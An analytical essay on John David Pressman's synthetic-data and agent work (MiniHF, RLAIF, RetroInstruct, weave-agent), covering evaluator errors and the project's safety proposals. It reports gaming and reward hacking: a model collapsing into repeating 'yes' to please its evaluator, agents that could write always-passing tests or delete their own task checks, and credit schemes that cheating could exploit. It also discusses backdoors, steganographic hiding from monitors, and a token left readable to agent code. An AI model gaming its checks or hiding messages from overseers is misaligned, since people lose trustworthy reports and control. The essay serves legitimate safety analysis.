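If this training runs too long, the model collapses into repeating "yes", as Pressman reports in the MiniHF README. A likely cause is that the response appears in the evaluator's context just before its answer. A language model tends to predict "yes" after many repetitions of the word, so such a response scores well on every question where "yes" is the expected answer.

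MiniHF has two safeguards, and neither removes this weakness. The frozen evaluator cannot drift along with the generator, but it makes the same mistake at every step. The README's example command also sets a `kl-weight` of 1.0. In the standard method, this is the weight β of a penalty for moving away from the original model, and training maximizes

E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x) is the score of text x, and KL measures how far the tuned model π has moved from the original π₀. The best possible π gives each text a probability proportional to π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β). With β at 1, tuning multiplies the probability of a text relative to one scoring 10 points lower by about 22,000. The penalty therefore limits the effect of small scoring errors, but a large error can still dominate the model's output.

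Pressman later concluded that RLAIF is really a way of making synthetic data. In the RetroInstruct README, Pressman explains that this becomes obvious with a replayable version, which saves the generated texts and can repeat the training on a fresh copy of the model. Nearly all the computation goes into writing and grading the texts rather than updating the model. Since developers who use RLAIF are already producing a dataset, they should ask how to make a good one.

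RLAIF is a poor fit for many tasks. To teach a conversation format, it relies on 256 tokens of unguided text and a vague question about whether the text follows the format, when a formal grammar could check that exactly. It can also reinforce only behavior that the generator already produces in response to the stored prompts. RLAIF's main advantage is online learning, in which each update builds on the one before, but Pressman thinks most of these tasks don't need it.

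Pressman also dismissed the reinforcement learning methods popular at the time as mostly a way for researchers to show off their intelligence. This was an overstatement, and Pressman later used reinforcement learning to tune weave-agent.

### RetroInstruct

RetroInstruct is Pressman's attempt to build such a dataset. Many developers had made instruction data by collecting ChatGPT's answers, but this usually breaks the provider's terms, and nobody can be sure the answers are right. RetroInstruct is named after backtranslation, which starts with a good answer and works back to a question.

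In backtranslation, a model can summarize a well-written, freely licensed essay into an outline, and then the outline into a prompt. Reversing the order gives a training example that goes from prompt to outline to essay. The example keeps the quality of the human-written essay, though the model only had to summarize. Backtranslation also helps when a model is better at one direction of a task. Pressman found that the language model Mixtral was better at breaking a word into component ideas than at guessing the word from those ideas, so its breakdowns could be reversed to make training data for guessing.

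Other kinds of text need more generation. Pressman gives this procedure for a corpus in the Morpheus format, which weave-agent uses in its orientation blocks:

1. Write a formal grammar for the format, so that a program can reject any text that breaks it.
2. Write some strong examples by hand.
3. Have weave continue them into new conversations, using the constitution's questions to guide the search.
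4. Read the results, save the better ones, and adjust the pipeline to produce a higher share of good text.
5. Once the pipeline is reliable enough, generate a large corpus without reading all of it.
6. Read a random sample to make sure the texts are good.
7. Train the model on the corpus, along with other datasets that help it generalize.
8. Optionally, use part of the corpus as prompts for RLAIF.

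RLAIF, once the main method, is now an optional last step. The grammar can reject every formatting error, but the evaluator can only reduce content errors, so a person has to write the first examples and read enough of the output to notice when the evaluator is wrong.

### Can a model learn from its own output?

An obvious objection is that anything a model writes is something it already knows. Pressman has three replies.

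One argument for training on the output is that a model can do more inside a search or an agent than in a single attempt, and training on the results teaches it to do those things "on instinct alone". This is more convincing for agents than for search, because an agent that runs a program or looks something up brings in results the model did not have. Weave's search picks from texts that the generator could have written anyway, so training on its choices makes rare successes common without adding any facts.

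Pressman also argues that a prompt can itself carry knowledge. Suppose a string of random-looking bytes made a model solve algebra problems it normally fails. Training the model on those solutions, with an ordinary request in place of the bytes, would improve its algebra. A carefully written prompt has a smaller effect of the same kind. But Pressman says much of the knowledge then comes from the person who wrote the prompt, so this reply is a stronger argument for using models to multiply human teaching than for having models teach themselves.

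The last reply is that errors build up only if generation adds more than the checks remove. Pressman's example is Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A model can write 100 bad proofs for each good one without harm, because Lean rejects the bad ones.

For text that no program can check, Pressman's 2024 guide to synthetic data works through a case with an imperfect filter. The generator is right 80% of the time, the classifier that judges its samples is also right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The classifier accepts 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of all samples correctly and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% wrongly. The accuracy of the accepted samples is

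0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.64 / 0.68 = 94.12%

The guide uses "incorrect" where this calculation requires "correct", but the arithmetic is right. The weak point is the assumption that the classifier's errors are independent of the generator's. In each row below, the classifier is right 80% of the time, and only the overlap between the two sets of errors changes.

| Overlap | Good samples accepted | Bad samples accepted | Accuracy after filtering |
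|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 64% | 4% | 94.1% |
| Classifier accepts half of the bad samples | 70% | 10% | 87.5% |
| Classifier accepts every bad sample | 80% | 20% | 80.0% |

In the last row the errors are fully shared. The classifier accepts everything, and the filter does nothing.

Weave-agent is at risk of this because, in the December 2024 program, both functions that ask an evaluator about a text call the same model that the agent runs on. A model can still be better at judging text than at writing it, and a different prompt may change which mistakes it makes. But if the model wrote a false statement because it learned something false in training, it will probably also accept that statement when evaluating it.

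Repeating the cycle makes independence even less likely. If a second round had independent errors, accuracy would rise from 94.1% to 98.5%. But the bad samples that survive the first round are the ones the classifier missed. A model trained on them may learn to make more mistakes of that kind, which the same classifier will miss again.

The Lean example also depends on a perfect checker. With 100 bad proofs for each good one, a checker that was right 99% of the time would accept about as many bad proofs as good ones. With the guide's 80%-accurate classifier, fewer than 4% of the accepted proofs would be valid.

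### What newer work adds

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) call synthetic data a standard component of training large language models, and they generated more than a trillion tokens to compare ways of making it. They had models rephrase web pages, so the content came from existing documents, as it does in backtranslation. Their work is therefore better evidence for the backtranslation part of RetroInstruct than for training a model on its own ideas.

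Meta's *Autodata* is closer to Pressman's first reply. Its agents build training data over repeated attempts, which gave strong gains over older synthetic data methods on scientific reasoning problems. Optimizing the agent that makes the data brought a larger gain. Meta describes the method as a way to turn computation used to generate text into better training, which is what Pressman wanted from weave. But scientific problems often have answers that can be checked, unlike most of the conversation and prose in RetroInstruct.

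The usual worry about such training is model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output lose rare material and accumulate errors. Manning, the publisher of a textbook on training models with human feedback, lists filtering, varied teacher models and human data as ways to prevent it. RetroInstruct uses filters and human text, but filters can also make the problem worse. If the evaluator prefers happy endings, every round of filtering removes more of the sad ones, even if no story contains an error.

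The textbook also notes that human preference labels are noisy but have little bias, while a model's labels are consistent but biased, and that model judges tend to favor their own output. It recommends sending hard or sensitive cases to people and having models label the rest, much as Pressman's procedure does before it moves to large batches.

### Training the evaluator

A better evaluator would weaken most of these objections, and Pressman proposes several ways to train one. Ordinary software can count the characters in a text or identify its parts of speech, so it can provide the answers to yes/no questions about them. Pressman expects a model trained on enough of these questions to also improve on questions that no program can answer.

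Answers to easier questions can also supply labels for a harder one. A model that cannot classify whether a scene expresses rage may still detect that someone harms or destroys something. If a model answers correctly only under an awkward prompt, its answers can become training data for a plainer prompt. These methods work only if the easier answers are right, and even then the label can be wrong, since a character who smashes a plate at a wedding may not be angry.

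Weave-agent runs the programs it writes, which gives it a more reliable source of labels. Pressman has since described training its evaluator on questions such as whether a program will run without errors, which running the program will show. This would address a fault in the tic-tac-toe trace, where programs that crashed scored higher than programs that worked.

The tests that the agent writes for its own actions need training too. The agent could learn to write tests that always pass, so Pressman would give credit to tests that lead to a verified success later. Such successes are rare, but the agent's tests give a score at every step, so the trained tests would provide a frequent estimate of the rare reward. In the tic-tac-toe run, the agent's own test scored the winning move as 0. This training should favor tests that would have recognized that move.

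Pressman expects an agent trained this way to turn down early chances to cheat, because cheating would not lead to the verified goal. Whether it does so depends on how the training divides the credit. Suppose finishing a task earns 1 point and saving a file, which usually comes before success, earns 0.05. An agent that can collect the smaller reward repeatedly earns more by saving the file 21 times than by finishing the task. The final test also has to be hard to pass by cheating, since every other score depends on it.

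Pressman tried part of this, tuning a LoRA with reinforcement learning after roughly every dozen runs, and reports slow improvement but gives no figures. Each round of training used all the samples collected so far, which Pressman says would eventually have become impractical.

### Readable data before new weights

Pressman's safety argument starts from the replayable version of RLAIF. The saved texts and the trained weights contain much of the same information, but only the texts are readable, while the weights can be run as a model but are extremely hard to interpret. Pressman therefore proposes moving back and forth between the two. A model writes down what it would learn, and people inspect it before training puts it into the weights. He argues that a system that improves or aligns itself should produce training data by default, unless it needs online learning.

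This gives people a chance to prevent a bad update. They can delete part of a corpus, or train two models on different versions and compare them. They can't do this with a direct change to the weights unless someone has saved the data behind it.

However, a large corpus is too long for anyone to read in full. If one document in 1,000 contains a harmful pattern, a person who reads 100 random documents has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. An automated reader could read everything, but it would have the same problem of shared errors if it came from the same model. People also need to understand what they approve, which is harder if the training is meant to teach a model things those people don't know.

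Reading the data also does not reveal how training on it will change the model. Pressman has discussed an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code. The model learned the coding habit and also became the kind of character that would deliberately write such code. A reviewer could have understood every program in the dataset without predicting this.

Pressman considers another objection, that text might not record the things we care about in a model. He calls this an empirical question and points to image generators, which produce highly specific pictures from a text model's internal representation of a prompt. The pictures show that these representations hold a lot of detail, but not that a model's written output contains everything that matters about its behavior.

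The other objection is that a model could hide messages in innocent-looking text (steganography). Pressman compares this to watermarking, which marks generated text with a faint pattern of word choices. Paraphrasing has so far defeated watermarks, so he suggests having a weaker model rewrite the corpus before training.

Paraphrasing should destroy a code that depends on exact wording, but it keeps the meaning, which can include a harmful pattern. If a corpus of business advice always recommends the same supplier, it will still do so after rewriting. A weaker model may also damage the material that made the data valuable, such as a long proof or a precise program, so the rewritten corpus would need checking again.

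### The specification's safety proposals

In the May 2024 specification, Pressman separately addresses how to protect an agent while it works, which inspecting data would not do. He argues that agents could be more reliable than chat assistants because users who delegate a task can wait longer, which leaves time for more checks on each decision. An agent also has a definite plan, so it can stop when events differ too much from the plan.

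Pressman expects people to attack agents that browse the web and does not claim to have a full solution. The specification proposes keeping agents out of settings where attackers will predictably take them over, using several networks that compensate for each other's weaknesses, and training them on attacks. It also suggests breaking a judgment into parts, since an altered image that fools a classifier into seeing a tiger may not fool it about whether the animal has four legs. A separate model could predict what should happen next if the classifier were right, so that a false classification would soon lead to a failed prediction.

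Backdoors are hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers. Pressman cites Anthropic research in which backdoors survived safety training, and theoretical work suggesting that inspecting the weights may never reveal some of them. The specification therefore adds checks to the generation process, including using models from different providers and randomly reversing whether "yes" or "no" is the safe answer, so that an attacker cannot train a model to always give the safe answer. Another idea is to add noise to the model's internal activity, which may disrupt a backdoor that depends on an exact string. Pressman's main concern is malicious text on the open web. A provider that deliberately built in a deeper backdoor might defeat these methods.

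The specification treats alignment mainly as a matter of how an agent plans. This requires good representations of human values in the evaluator, a tendency not to suggest unethical actions in the first place, and an "evaluation author", the model that writes the tests, that avoids Goodhart's law even under heavy training. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people or programs optimize for it. The last requirement assumes a solution to much of the original problem, since MiniHF's "yes" failure is a case of Goodhart's law. To mitigate this, Pressman suggests training in many small rounds, so that no single round takes the model far from familiar data. Between rounds, the agent would combine new experience with its established values in a process that Pressman compares to dreaming or prayer.

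Much of this remained a proposal, as the table shows.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Readable record of the run, saved at every tick | Built into weave-agent |
| Tests after each action | Built into weave-agent |
| Evaluator frozen during RLAIF | Built into MiniHF |
| Tuning weave-agent on its own runs | Tried by Pressman, with no figures |
| Checks by models from different providers | Proposed |
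| Adversarial training and noise tests for backdoors | Proposed |
| Test-writing model that resists gaming | Proposed |

The December 2024 program also runs the agent's code in the same Python process as the framework, so an action program can delete or replace the permanent tests on its own task. Training an agent to maximize verified rewards would require moving the verification somewhere the agent cannot change it. Before a run, the program deletes the file that holds an access token to keep the token out of the traces, but it leaves a copy in an environment variable that the agent's code can read.

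Little independent assessment of these ideas exists, and Pressman has said he is confused by how few people take an interest in them. In one online exchange, a commenter suspected that models will not learn good judgment until their training includes the real consequences of careless work. Another reply was that longer tasks will supply those consequences, because cheating on an early step makes later steps fail. Pressman thought a more immediate obstacle was continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new experience without retraining on everything it has collected.
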